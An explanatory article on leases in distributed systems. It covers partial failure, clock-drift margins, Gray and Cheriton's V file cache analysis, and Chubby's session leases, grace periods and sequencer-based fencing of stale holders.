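# Leases in distributed systems and what they guarantee under partial failure

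## Locks, leases and partial failure

A lease is a right that one program grants to another for a limited time and that expires unless the grantor extends it. Leases are used in distributed systems, where programs on separate machines do a common job and communicate only by messages. A file server may lease a workstation the right to read from its own copy of a file, and a group of database servers may lease one member the right to act as leader and decide the order of everyone's changes. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the mechanism to keep copies of files consistent, and defined a lease as a time-limited contract that gives the holder "specified rights over property".

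The grantor of a lease is the service that issues, extends and times it. The holder is the process, or running program, that receives the lease, and the term is how long the lease lasts. The resource is whatever the lease should protect, such as a file, a database or an outside service. A renewal is an extension of the lease before its term runs out. Holders often renew by heartbeat, a short message that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running and reachable.

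### A worker that stops answering

The lease is based on an older device, the lock. A lock is a right that only one process can hold at a time, and in its plain form it lasts until the holder gives it up. Suppose two workers each add an entry to the same file on a shared server by reading the file, adding the entry and writing the whole file back. If both read before either writes, the second write erases the first worker's entry. A lock service prevents this by making worker B wait until worker A, which holds the lock, has read the file, written it back and released the lock.

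Suppose that A acquires the lock and then stops answering messages from the lock service. A may have crashed, or it may be alive but very slow. Martin Kleppmann's 2016 notes on the Redlock lock algorithm list ordinary causes of such pauses, including garbage collection (the automatic clearing of unused memory), which has sometimes halted programs for several minutes. The message or the reply may also be lost or late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to cross the network. There may also be a partition, a network fault that leaves machines running but unable to reach each other. A partition can cut A off from the lock service but not from the file server, in which case A keeps working with no sign of a fault.

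*A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) treats partial failure as a fundamental difference between programs on one machine and programs on many. On a single machine, a failure either brings down everything that was working together or is visible to the operating system. In a distributed system, one machine or link can fail while the rest carry on. No common agent can determine which one failed, and a dead network link looks the same as a dead processor at its far end.

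Retrying a request does not help much either. A timeout is a limit on how long a program waits for a reply, and when it expires, the program can only guess what happened. Waldo and colleagues give the example of an application that places jobs in a queue and crashes whenever a request times out. Its programmer makes it retry each request until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run two or more times, because requests that seemed to have failed had arrived.

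### Three responses to silence

The lock service can leave the lock with A until A comes back. The file then stays as it is, but B may wait forever. NFS, the network file system from Sun Microsystems, shows how disruptive such waiting can be, although there the client waits for the server. Under its "hard mount" setting, a program that needs an unreachable file server hangs until the server returns. Waldo and colleagues describe how one crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed unrelated to it.

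The service can instead take the lock back as soon as A fails to reply. This is the best response if A has crashed, but if A is only slow or cut off, two workers are now writing to the same file. According to Gray and Cheriton, the later version of the Andrew file system took a similar risk. Its server was supposed to notify workstations when a file they had copied changed, but if it could not reach a workstation, it allowed the change anyway. The workstation could then keep using the old data with no sign of trouble, though a check every ten minutes limited how long this lasted.

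With a lease, the service and A agree in advance, while they can still communicate, that A's right to use the file lasts for (say) 60 seconds and that A will stop using it then unless it has renewed. If A stops responding, the service waits until the 60 seconds have run out and then gives the right to B. If A crashed, it is not starting any new writes. If A is running but unreachable, it has also stopped using the file, provided that its clock works and its program follows the agreement. The service does not need to know which happened, only that the time has passed on its own clock. Gray and Cheriton regarded this way of drawing conclusions, possibly with no communication at all, as a fundamental aspect of distributed systems with uses well beyond file copies.

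The argument depends on how far the two clocks can diverge while the machines are out of contact. This is determined by clock drift, the difference in rate between them. They need not show the same time of day, since the grantor can state the term as a duration. Suppose drift never exceeds 1 per cent. A starts its stopwatch when it asks for the lease, before the service grants it, and stops work when the stopwatch reads 59 seconds. Even if A's clock is the slower one, the service's clock then shows less than 60 seconds since the grant. Course slides from Duke University call such a margin slack time.

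A clock error larger than the margin is dangerous when the grantor's clock is fast or the holder's is slow, because the grantor can then pass the right to B while A is still using it. The opposite errors, a slow clock at the grantor or a fast one at the holder, only cause some waiting and extra messages.

*How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* (Lampson, 1996) describes a lease as a lock with a timeout and sets out the trade-off in choosing its term. A short term means a short wait after a failure but frequent renewals. A long term requires fewer renewals, but if a worker dies just after renewing, B may have to wait a long time for the lease to expire.

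### Safety and liveness

These choices affect a system's safety and liveness. A safety property asserts that nothing bad ever happens, while a liveness property asserts that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) explains both with traffic lights: green in two crossing directions at once violates safety, and a light stuck on red violates liveness. Lampson states that a finite sequence of events can always show a safety violation, but no finite sequence can show a liveness violation, because the good thing might still happen. A driver at a long red light can't tell whether the light is slow or broken, and Worker B has much the same problem while waiting for a lock.

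A lock that stays with its holder forever is safe but not live, because a crashed holder would block every other client. If the service instead takes the lock back at the first missed reply, other clients can proceed, but the original holder may still be running and using the resource. A lease provides both safety and liveness, but it requires an assumption about time.

### What a system may assume about time

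Theorists distinguish three models by how much a system can rely on timing. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines them using two upper bounds, one on how long a message takes to arrive and one on how much faster one processor can run than another.

In a synchronous system, message delays and process pauses have upper bounds that the designer knows in advance, so a long enough silence proves that something has failed. Few real systems meet these conditions. Kleppmann remarks that firm limits on process pauses are typical of things like car airbags. In an asynchronous system, a message may take any length of time and a process may pause for any length of time, so silence doesn't prove that anything has failed.

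A partially synchronous system lies between these. Dwork and colleagues give two versions. In one, the bounds exist but nobody knows their values beforehand. In the other, the values are known but the bounds hold only from some unknown moment onwards. The second version describes a data centre fairly well, because the network there works well most of the time but has unpredictable bad spells. Taken literally, this version requires the bounds to hold forever after that moment, but Dwork and colleagues point out that they need to hold only long enough for a protocol to finish.

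Leases do not fit neatly into any of the three models. The reasoning about worker A needs no limit on message delay, and Gray and Cheriton state that lost messages, partitions and crashes leave the copies of a file consistent. However, the reasoning does need a known limit on clock drift. This timing assumption is weaker than full synchrony, but safety depends on it, and an asynchronous system does not provide it.

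### When the grantor fails

If a single grantor crashes, it can issue no more leases until it recovers. Many services therefore run the grantor as several replicas, which have to agree on who holds each lease. Getting replicas to agree on one value even when a minority of them fail is called consensus. The usual solutions require a majority to accept a value. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two conflicting values cannot both be chosen. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a lock service at Google that usually has five replicas and needs three of them running. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no consensus protocol can guarantee to finish in a fully asynchronous system if even one process may crash, essentially because the others cannot tell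 a crashed process from a very slow one. They took this as a reason to look for more realistic timing assumptions. Dwork and colleagues supplied some, along with protocols that never let two correct replicas disagree, however late messages arrive, and that finish once the network settles. These protocols need 2*t* + 1 replicas to tolerate *t* crashes. Paxos, the protocol Chubby uses, is likewise safe regardless of timing and needs clocks only for liveness. Because consensus takes a lot of communication, Lampson advises using it to grant and renew the lease, and letting the holder work alone in between.

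All of this assumes that a faulty component stops, slows down or loses messages. A component that behaves arbitrarily or deceptively, for instance by sending different answers to different machines, has suffered a Byzantine failure. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating one traitor requires at least four generals. Ordinary leases do not attempt to tolerate Byzantine failures. Gray and Cheriton exclude certain Byzantine failures from their guarantee, including a clock that runs badly wrong. A holder that ignores the end of its term also falls outside the guarantee, which depends on the holder stopping when the lease expires.

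### Three promises

People who rely on a lease may expect that the right it grants will become available again, that the grantor will recognise only one holder at a time, or that only one holder at a time will affect the resource. These guarantees rest on different assumptions.

A lease guarantees that the right will become available again. This is a liveness guarantee, and the easiest one to keep. It requires the grantor's clock to move forward and, if the grantor is replicated, a majority of the replicas to be running and able to communicate with each other. It does not depend on the holder's condition. An inaccurate clock at the grantor changes only when the right becomes free.

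The grantor uses its own records to recognise only one holder at a time. A single server issues no new lease until the old one has expired or the holder has released it, and a group of replicas uses consensus. This doesn't depend on the holder's clock either. If A's clock has stopped, the grantor's records will still list only B as the holder once A's term is over, but A may be writing to the file.

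Expiry alone does not secure the remaining promise, that only one holder will affect the file, which is what matters to anyone who depends on it. Kleppmann gives the standard counterexample. Client A checks its lease, finds it valid, and pauses just before it writes. During the pause the lease expires, and client B acquires a new one and writes. A then resumes, writes, and damages B's work. Checking the lease later in the program does not prevent this, because A can still pause between the last check and the write. Burrows describes a case in which A sends a request while it holds the lock and then fails. B takes over, and A's request, delayed in the network, arrives afterwards. A stale holder is one whose lease has expired but which still acts, or whose earlier requests are still arriving.

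Time alone could exclude stale holders only if pauses, message delays and the duration of the write were bounded, as well as clock drift, which comes close to requiring a synchronous system. Lampson addressed part of this in 1996 by requiring that writes take bounded time, so that each one either fails or comes before any operation that starts after expiry. He warned that the disks of the day made this a serious problem. The other remedy is to make the resource check each request, usually with a fencing token, a number that rises with every grant so the resource can reject requests from earlier holders. In the example of the two workers, this means changing the file server as well as the lock service. An unchanged file server will accept A's late write because the lock is only advisory. As Burrows says of Chubby's locks, it conflicts with other attempts to acquire the same lock but does not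 prevent access to the file.

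## The V file cache and the first analysis of leases

Gray and Cheriton designed leases for V, a distributed operating system at Stanford University whose workstations kept their files on shared servers. Each V file server granted the leases on its own files and also made every change to them, unlike the separate lock service in the two-worker example.

To avoid fetching the same file repeatedly, a V workstation kept recently used files in a cache, a store of local copies. A cached copy goes out of date as soon as another workstation changes the original. Gray and Cheriton wanted programs to get the same results as if there were only one copy of each file. A workstation could achieve this by asking the server before every read whether its copy was still current. The prototype of the Andrew file system did this, and its server became overloaded as the system grew. Alternatively, the server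 could notify workstations of changes, but this fails when a notice doesn't arrive.

### Reads, writes and approvals

When a V workstation reads a file from the server, the reply contains the data and a lease with a term of, say, 10 seconds. During the term, the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can answer further reads from its cache without sending any messages. After the term, it must request an extension from the server before using the copy again. If the file has changed, the server sends the new data.

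A V lease entitles a workstation to read its own copy of a file and to be consulted before anyone changes the original. It is not an exclusive lock, because several workstations can hold leases on the same file at once.

Writes go straight to the server (write-through). The server requests approval from every workstation that holds an unexpired lease on the file, and a workstation that approves discards its copy. The write proceeds once each holder has approved or its lease has expired. While a write is waiting, the server grants no new leases on that file, since a steady stream of readers could otherwise postpone the write forever.

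In his doctoral thesis, *Performance and Fault-Tolerance in a Cache for Distributed File Service*, Gray (1990) reduced the protocol to one condition for each side. The server must not perform a write until every holder of an unexpired lease has approved it. The cache may return its copy only if its lease covers the whole period from when it fetched or last checked the file until some time after the read request arrived, and it approved no write in that period. Both sides can meet their conditions even if no messages get through, because the server can always wait and the cache can always decline to use its copy.

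### Installing a new version of latex

Gray and Cheriton illustrate the protocol with latex, a program for formatting documents. When a diskless workstation runs latex, it fetches the program file from the server and receives a 10-second lease. If the user runs latex again 5 seconds later, the workstation uses its cached copy. After 10 seconds, it has to check with the server first. The cache also needs a lease on the file's name and permissions, because the workstation looks these up each time it opens the file. Renaming the file therefore counts as a write.

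Suppose that 6 seconds after the server granted the lease, an administrator installs a new version of latex. Normally the server requests the workstation's approval, the workstation discards its copy and approves, and the installation proceeds almost at once.

If the workstation crashed at 4 seconds, it cannot send its approval. The server waits until the lease expires at 10 seconds and then installs the new version, so the crash delays the administrator by 4 seconds.

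If a partition cuts the workstation off at 4 seconds, the server does the same, since it cannot distinguish this case from a crash. The user can keep running the old latex until the lease ends, which is correct because the server has not yet installed the new version. After that, the workstation cannot use its copy until it reaches the server again.

The server may also fail. Suppose it crashes at 3 seconds, before the installation, and restarts at 7 seconds with no record of who holds leases. It needs only one number on disk, the longest term it had granted. It then delays writes to all files for that long, here until 17 seconds, by which time every lease from before the crash has expired. A full record of leases on disk would shorten the delay, but Gray and Cheriton judged that the extra disk traffic was unlikely to be worthwhile unless terms were much longer than the recovery time. Gray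 adds that if the server always takes longer to restart than the longest term, it needs no further delay.

### How much traffic a lease saves

The model in the 1989 paper has one server, one file and N workstations. On average, each workstation reads the file R times a second and writes it W times a second, at random and independent moments. At each write, S caches hold a copy.

The workstation gets less use from the lease than the server's term t_s suggests. Its effective term is

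t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here m_prop is the time a message spends travelling, m_proc is the time a machine takes to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for the difference between the two clocks. If these deductions use up the whole term, the lease is worse than having no lease, because writers have to ask workstations for approval even though those workstations never benefited from it.

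Each extension of a lease costs the server two messages, a request and a reply. It covers the read that prompted it and, on average, R·t_c further reads, so only one read in every 1 + R·t_c involves the server. For a write to a shared file, the server sends one multicast message, which goes to all the holders at once, and receives S − 1 approvals. The writer's own approval comes with its request. The server therefore handles, per second,

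2NR/(1 + R·t_c) + NSW

messages to keep the copies consistent. If only one cache holds the file, the second part disappears, because the writer needs nobody else's approval.

With a term of zero, every read requires a check and the load is 2NR. A lease reduces the load when the sum above is smaller than 2NR. Gray and Cheriton define a benefit factor α = 2R/(SW), which is roughly the ratio of reads to writes, adjusted for the cost of sharing. The condition then becomes α > 1 together with

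t_c > 1/(R(α − 1))

In Gray's thesis, R is 1.44 and W is 0.0399. If ten caches share the file, α is about 7.2, and any effective term longer than about 0.11 seconds reduces the load. With more than 72 caches, α falls below 1 and no term reduces the load. Gray warns that the estimates already fail at fewer than twenty caches, because so many simultaneous replies would compete for the network and for server memory.

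Kon and Mandel later refined the model in *SODA* to account for leases that a write cuts short. They compared leases with the Sprite file system's method, which sends every read to the server while several clients have a file open and at least one may change it. Without multicast, leases produce less traffic than Sprite's method exactly when R/W > N − 1, regardless of the lease term. For five workstations sharing a file, this means more than four reads for every write.

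### What the measurements cover

Gray and Cheriton took their numbers from a trace, or record, of file accesses made while a workstation recompiled the V file server. The workstation read files at a rate of 0.864 a second. With a 10-second term and the clock allowance of 0.1 seconds given in Gray's thesis, t_c is about 9.9 seconds and 1 + R·t_c is about 9.6. The formula therefore predicts about a tenth of the consistency traffic of a zero term, which agrees with the published 10 per cent. Consistency checks made up 30 per cent of the server's traffic with a zero term, so the 10-second term cut total traffic by 27 per cent. That left it 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expired.

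This evidence is one trace from one client, which Gray and Cheriton replayed in a simulation of the cache and server. The result was close to the formula's prediction for an unshared file. The simulated leases did slightly better because real programs access files in bursts, so a single extension covers more reads. A trace from one client contains no writes to shared files, so the published results for sharing are calculated from the model, which predicts, for example, a 20 per cent reduction in total traffic for ten caches. A reviewer on the blog Emptysquare describes the evaluation as "so many steps removed from reality" and also complains that the paper specifies the protocol loosely.

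Gray's thesis used three traces, again each from a single workstation: a build of a file server, a standard benchmark for the Andrew file system, and two runs of latex on a conference paper. In simulation, 10-second leases removed between 89 and 95 per cent of the consistency checks. Total server traffic fell by about 40 per cent for the build, a third for the benchmark and 11 per cent for latex, compared with the same cache when it checked with the server on every use. The savings depended on caching names and permissions as well as file contents, because otherwise the workstation would have contacted the server each time it opened a file and leases would have saved nothing. The prototype cache supported leases, but Gray had only partly implemented a file server to go with it.

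Kon and Mandel tested a working system on four PCs running Linux. Reads from the cache were at least 13 times as fast as reads over the network. Reads that went to the server were about 20 per cent slower than in the ordinary Linux version of NFS, because maintaining the cache took extra work.

### Choosing a term

A short term is useful mainly when something fails, because it limits how long an unreachable workstation can delay a write and how long a restarted server must hold back all writes. It also reduces what Gray and Cheriton call false sharing, in which a writer has to consult a workstation that has stopped using the file but still holds a lease on it. The memory needed to record leases matters less, since a hundred leases for one client take up about a kilobyte.

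A longer term reduces renewals, but each added second cuts fewer than the one before. At 0.864 reads a second, the formula gives 19 per cent of the zero-term consistency traffic for a 5-second term, 10 per cent for 10 seconds and 4 per cent for 30 seconds. Lengthening the term from 10 to 30 seconds would remove only about another 2 per cent of the server's original total traffic, while tripling the longest wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton therefore recommended about 10 seconds for this workload.

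Renewing leases delays users more on slower networks. For a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the 1989 paper estimates that a 10-second term slows programs by 10.1 per cent compared with an infinite term. Gray's thesis puts the slowdown at about 1 per cent for the same round trip. The formula seems to support the lower figure, since at the 1989 read rate the average read would wait about 10 milliseconds, and reads were more than a second apart.

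The server can vary the lease term by workstation and by file. It can give a distant workstation a longer lease to make up for the time lost in transit, and a term of zero for a file that many workstations keep changing. Standard commands and libraries, at the other extreme, accounted for almost half the reads in the 1989 trace and none of the writes. For these, Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server regularly multicast an extension to all workstations. To install a new version of a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the existing leases to expire, without needing to know who holds them.

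A workstation can also renew its leases before they expire, as holders that send heartbeats do, so that reads never have to wait for a renewal. But an idle workstation then keeps sending requests and keeps its leases on files that nobody is reading.

### One lease for many files

A workstation sends fewer requests when each renewal covers many files. In Gray's simulation of the build trace, a workstation that renewed all its leases together sent 0.068 requests a second, compared with 0.103 when it renewed public and private files separately.

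The designers of Echo, a file system at Digital Equipment Corporation, went further and used a single lease for the whole session between a workstation and a server. *A Coherent Distributed File Cache With Directory Write-behind* (Mann, Birrell and colleagues, 1993) says that they developed leases "simultaneously and independently" of Gray and adopted his term when they learned of his work. The 1989 paper is consistent with this, since it cites Echo and says that Echo's tokens, which are rights to use cached data, can be regarded as limited-term leases. Echo was also used more in practice than the V prototype. *The Echo Distributed File System* (Birrell, Hisgen and colleagues) reports that it was the main file system for a large group of researchers, and Kon and Mandel say its use ended in the summer of 1992.

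Echo workstations could delay sending changes to the server. This made writing faster, but it required the right to write to be exclusive, and a workstation whose lease expired during a network fault had to discard any changes it had not sent. Mann and colleagues had expected workstations to lose their tokens because of network faults very rarely, but it happened often enough that they regretted not keeping better track of whether any changes had been lost.

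On the World Wide Web, a reader may return to the same page only after several minutes. A 10-second lease would have expired by then, so the browser would have to contact the server every time. An hour-long lease would avoid this, but one unreachable browser could then delay a change for up to an hour. *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* (Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, 1998) proposed giving each client a long lease on each object and a short lease on a volume, which is a group of related objects on one server. A client needs both leases to use its copy, and the server can make a change as soon as either has expired. An unreachable client can therefore delay a change for no longer than the shorter lease, and one renewal of the volume lease covers every object in the group. In simulations based on records of web use, a version of this scheme needed 40 per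 cent fewer messages than ordinary leases when both limited write delays to 100 seconds.

### The drift margin

The allowance ε in the formula for t_c is valid only if the two clocks show nearly the same time of day. If the server gives the term as a duration instead, only clock drift matters. Mann and colleagues call this fortunate, because machines that cannot communicate cannot synchronise their clocks.

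Like worker A, the holder must count the lease term from the moment it sent the request. If it counted from the arrival of a reply that had spent 3 seconds in the network, it would keep using its copy for 3 seconds after the lease had ended at the server. The formula for t_c uses average message times, which are good enough for estimating traffic but don't protect against one very late reply.

The remaining risk is that the clocks run at different rates. Suppose that the rate of each clock may be wrong by up to a fraction ρ, in either direction. The worst combination is a fast clock at the server and a slow one at the holder. The server's clock can count off the term T in as little as T/(1 + ρ) seconds of real time. If the holder stops when its own clock has counted h seconds, up to h/(1 − ρ) seconds of real time may have passed. The holder stops in time if

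h/(1 − ρ) ≤ T/(1 + ρ)

and so the latest safe moment to stop, on the holder's clock, is

h = T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For a 10-second term and clocks accurate to within 1 per cent, this gives 10 × 0.99/1.01, or 9.80 seconds. The margin is about twice ρ because both clocks can be wrong, in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the two clocks differed by at most 1 per cent, so worker A could safely stop at 59 seconds of a 60-second lease. If each clock could be wrong by 1 per cent, A would have to stop by 58.8 seconds.

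The server can add the margin instead. In *Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000), the client uses the full term T, counted from when it sent its message, and the server waits longer. If the two clocks' rates differ by at most a fraction δ, the server waits T(1 + δ) before it gives the client's locks to another client. Clocks that are each accurate to within 1 per cent can differ by about 2 per cent, so the server would wait 10.2 seconds for a 10-second lease. It starts this timer only when a client fails to respond, and from then on it acknowledges no messages from that client, since an acknowledgement would renew the lease. As long as every client responds, the server keeps no record of leases.

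The table shows what happens to a 10-second lease with the 9.80-second stopping rule when one clock is wrong by 5 per cent, which is more than the margin allows, and the other is exact. In this example, the server grants the lease at the moment the holder asks for it.

| Faulty clock | What happens in real time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server, 5% fast | The server ends the lease after 9.52 s; the holder stops at 9.80 s | The holder may read old data for 0.28 s |
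| Holder, 5% slow | The server ends the lease after 10 s; the holder stops at 10.32 s | The holder may read old data for 0.32 s |
| Server, 5% slow | The server ends the lease after 10.53 s; the holder stops at 9.80 s | A writer may wait about half a second longer |
| Holder, 5% fast | The server ends the lease after 10 s; the holder stops at 9.34 s | The holder renews sooner than necessary |

Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much less common than crashes or lost messages. They suggested putting the time in lease messages so that machines could detect a faulty clock quickly.

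### Why a stale holder does little harm in V

Byzantine failures lie outside Gray and Cheriton's guarantee, but a faulty workstation can do only limited damage through the lease protocol, because each workstation's view of the files depends only on itself and the server. If a workstation ignores the end of its lease, only its own users see old data. If it refuses to approve a write, the write waits until that workstation's lease expires. A faulty server is more serious, because any workstation may use old data if the server's clock runs fast or the server forgets its leases after a restart.

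The guarantee also requires every write to go through the server that grants the leases. If a workstation's write arrives after its lease has expired, the server handles it like any other write, consulting the current holders before making the change. A stale holder in V can therefore read old data but cannot change a file without the server first consulting the current holders. A process pause between checking the lease and returning the data is harmless because the read counts as happening at the time of the check.

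V's leases still would not prevent the lost entry in the two-worker example, because both workers could read the current file and the server would then accept both writes. Gray distinguishes the consistency of individual reads and writes from rules that span several operations and need additional mechanisms. Worker A needs an exclusive right to the file to keep B out while A reads, edits and writes it.

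In Storage Tank, an IBM file system described by Burns and colleagues, clients obtain locks from a server over one network and write directly to shared disks over another. A client that has lost contact with the server may therefore still be able to reach the disks. A conventional file server can refuse a request from a client whose lock it has given to someone else, but the Storage Tank server never receives the request. Google's Chubby doesn't receive such requests either when its locks protect files or databases on other machines.

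## Chubby: sessions, grace periods and sequencers

Programs at Google use Chubby's locks mainly to choose a leader. The Google File System (GFS), for example, has one master server and uses a Chubby lock to choose which machine it will be. A leader may hold its lock for hours or days, and Burrows calls such locks coarse-grained. Moving one to a new holder can create a lot of recovery work for the service that relies on it, so he wanted locks to survive short Chubby failures.

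A Chubby installation, called a cell, usually serves one data centre. One of its five replicas acts as master and handles all client requests. The replicas grant the master a master lease, and the master grants each client a session lease. *Bodega* (2025), a paper on fast reads from replicated data, distinguishes leases that a protocol uses internally from leases that users obtain as locks. Chubby's master lease is internal, and clients never deal with it. Their locks depend on the session lease.

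### The master lease

A replica becomes master when a majority of the replicas vote for it and promise not to elect a different master for the next few seconds, a period called the master lease. The replicas renew the lease as long as the master keeps winning the vote.

The master lease makes reads more efficient. *Paxos Made Live* (Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone, 2007), which describes the replicated database that Google built for Chubby, explains why the lease is needed. A master that loses contact with the other replicas cannot tell whether they have elected a successor and changed the data. If it answered a read from its own copy, the client might get an old value. Running a round of Paxos for every read would prevent this, but it adds a lot of work because reads usually make up a large share of operations. While the master lease lasts, no successor can exist, so the master can answer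 from its own copy. Writes don't need the lease, because each one has to reach a majority of the replicas anyway.

In this database, the replicas reject Paxos messages from all but the current master until the lease expires. The master uses a shorter timeout than the other replicas, to allow for clock drift, and renews the lease by regularly submitting a dummy heartbeat entry to Paxos. Masters kept their leases for several days at a time. If the master crashes, the others must wait for the lease to expire before they elect a new one. Burrows mentions two recent elections that took 4 and 6 seconds, but others took as long as 30 seconds.

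Another problem was that a master with an unreliable connection could repeatedly lose and regain its role. Paxos ranks successive masters by a sequence number. While the old master was cut off, the other replicas elected a new one, but the old master's attempts to run Paxos could raise its own number above the new master's. It could then replace the new master when it reconnected. Chandra and colleagues made the current master raise its number periodically, which prevented most of these changes.

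### A session from KeepAlive to expiry

A client keeps its locks, open files and cached copies of Chubby's files as long as its session lasts. One lease covers all of these, as in Echo. The master guarantees not to end the session before the lease runs out, and it may extend the lease but not shorten it.

The client renews the lease with a heartbeat called a KeepAlive. The master holds each KeepAlive until the current lease is close to expiring, then replies with a new end time, extending the lease by 12 seconds by default. The client immediately sends another KeepAlive, so the master nearly always has one waiting.

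The master can also use a waiting KeepAlive to reach a client quickly. When a client wants to change a file, the master answers the KeepAlives of all clients that may have a copy and tells them to discard it. Each client acknowledges the notice in its next KeepAlive, so it cannot renew its lease without doing so. The change goes ahead once every such client has acknowledged the notice or its lease has expired, much as in V. If one of them has just crashed, the write can take tens of seconds.

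The client has to stop relying on the lease before the master ends it, so it keeps an earlier deadline. V's holders counted from the moment they sent their request. In Chubby, that would waste much of the lease, because the master holds the request for several seconds before replying. The client instead makes cautious assumptions about how long the reply was in transit and how fast the master's clock may run compared with its own. If a reply took longer than the client assumed, the deadline would be too late.

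The table shows one session during a failure of the master. It uses the default lease extension of 12 seconds, the default grace period of 45 seconds and the usual interval of 7 seconds between KeepAlives. The other times are invented. Each extension is measured from the master's reply, and the client sets its deadline one second early.

| Time | Master | Client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Answers a KeepAlive; the lease runs to 12 s | Sets its deadline to 11 s and sends the next KeepAlive |
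| 7 s | Answers again; the lease runs to 19 s | Moves its deadline to 18 s and sends another KeepAlive |
| 9 s | Crashes | Notices nothing yet |
| 18 s | The cell still has no master | Reaches its deadline; the session is in jeopardy and the grace period starts |
| 30 s | A new master takes over | Is still looking for a master |
| 31 s | Rejects a KeepAlive with an old epoch number, then accepts the retry | Learns that the session has survived and continues |
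| 63 s | Only if no master has answered by now | Treats the session as expired |

At 18 seconds, the client can no longer be sure that it has a session. The Chubby library in the client's program empties the cache, blocks the application's calls to Chubby and sends the application a "jeopardy" event. If a KeepAlive succeeds during the grace period, the library sends a "safe" event, and the application has only been delayed, in this example by 13 seconds. Otherwise the library sends an "expired" event and the blocked calls return errors. Because of the grace period, services that take a long time to start don't have to restart after every slow election.

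The grace period does not extend the lease. If the master keeps running and a partition cuts off only the client, the master may end the session at 19 seconds and release the client's locks, while the client keeps waiting until 63 seconds. A client in jeopardy may therefore have already lost its lock. The library blocks calls to Chubby but does not control what the application sends to a file server or a database, so the application has to suspend that work itself when it receives the jeopardy event.

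Most of a cell's traffic is lease renewals. In one cell that Burrows describes, 22,000 clients connected directly to the master, which received between 1,000 and 2,000 requests a second. KeepAlives made up 93 per cent of these requests, and attempts to acquire a lock made up 31 in a million, or roughly one every 16 to 32 seconds. A heavily loaded master can therefore reduce its load by lengthening leases from 12 seconds to as much as 60.

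Chubby originally sent KeepAlives over TCP. When a network is congested, TCP waits longer before resending lost data, regardless of when a lease will expire. Many clients lost their sessions this way, so Google moved KeepAlives to UDP, which does not slow down under congestion.

Chubby became more popular as a directory of network addresses than as a lock service because one stream of KeepAlives keeps any number of cached files valid. DNS instead gives each address a fixed lifetime, after which a program must look it up again. If 3,000 processes all communicate with each other and the lifetime is 60 seconds, they make 150,000 lookups a second, three times what a typical DNS server of the day could handle. A single Chubby master on similar hardware served 90,000 clients.

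### When the master fails

The master runs the timer for session leases, so the timer stops when the master crashes. Burrows considers this legitimate because it has the same effect as extending every client's lease. Like a slow clock at the grantor, a stopped timer can only delay the lock's transfer to another client. The holder's own deadline does not move, and no other client can obtain the lock in the meantime because there is no master to grant it. If the holder has also crashed, its lock stays unavailable for longer.

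The new master can recover the sessions and locks from the replicated database, but not the time left on each lease. Like a restarted V file server, it therefore allows for the longest lease that may still be running.

The new master first chooses a new epoch number, which clients must include in every call. It rejects calls with an older number and supplies the current one so that the client can try again. This protects it from old messages sent to a previous master, which may have run on the same machine. Suppose a client tries to release a lock just before a crash, and the message gets stuck in the network. After the new master takes over, the client releases the lock again and later reacquires it. If the old message then arrived and the master acted on it, the client would lose a lock it was still using. Old messages can cause trouble even when every clock is right. *PaxosLease Revisited*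 (2026) found such a case in a different protocol, where a sequence of events gives one lease two owners.

The new master returns to normal service in stages. At first it only tells clients where to find it. Once it has rebuilt its records, it accepts KeepAlives and tells each client that the master has changed. The client then empties its cache, since it may have missed notices about changed files. The master accepts other operations only after every client has acknowledged the change or let its session expire.

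A shortcut once weakened this last safeguard. Recording every session in the database overloaded the master when many processes started together, so Google let the master delay recording a session until the client tried to change something or acquire a lock. After a crash, the next master might therefore have no record of some clients that had only read files. If all the recorded clients reported back quickly, it could begin to accept changes while the others were still reading old copies. The revised design records no sessions, and the new master always waits for the longest possible lease. Burrows expected this to make little difference, since in a large cell some client nearly always fails to report back.

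Chandra and colleagues found a similar gap inside the master. A replica could receive a request as master, lose that role, regain it, and then complete the request. Chubby's code relied on such a request failing, but the new database let it succeed. Checking the replica's role at the beginning and end of the request would not have helped, because it was master both times. Chandra and colleagues added a second epoch number, stored in the database, that stays the same only while one replica is master without interruption. Every database operation checks this number and fails if it has changed.

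Burrows writes that the code for replacing a master was "a rich source of interesting bugs", partly because it rarely runs. A test that deliberately caused failures in the new system found five more bugs of this kind in its first two weeks.

### When an old request arrives late

Epoch numbers protect the cell from old messages, but not a file server elsewhere. If worker A sends a write while holding the lock and then crashes, the delayed write can still reach the file server after worker B has acquired the lock and changed the file. Both leases worked as intended, since the master never recognised two holders at once.

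One solution is to number every message in a system so that machines process them in a consistent order. Burrows judged this too much work to add to large existing systems, so Chubby instead numbers only the requests that depend on a lock. The lock's holder can ask for a sequencer, a short string that contains the lock's name, its mode (exclusive or shared), and its generation number. The generation number rises each time the lock goes from free to held, so it can serve as a fencing token.

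If the generation number was 7 when A acquired the lock, A sends a sequencer containing 7 with its write. When B acquires the lock, the number rises to 8. A file server with its own Chubby session can check a sequencer against its cached information about the lock. A server without a session can remember the most recent sequencer it has received. After it receives B's first request, it rejects A's late write because 7 is lower than 8.

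If A's write arrives before any request from B, a server that only keeps track of sequencers will accept it. In this example, that does no harm as long as B includes its sequencer when it reads the file. B's read then either comes after A's write and includes A's entry, or comes first and causes the server to reject A's write.

Burrows estimates that electing a leader and protecting an existing file server in this way adds one value to each write request and two statements to the code, one to acquire the lock and one in the file server to reject outdated writes. He gives this as a reason to offer a lock service instead of a consensus library, which would require developers to restructure their programs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites sequencers as the precedent for its treatment of workers that resume after their leases have expired.

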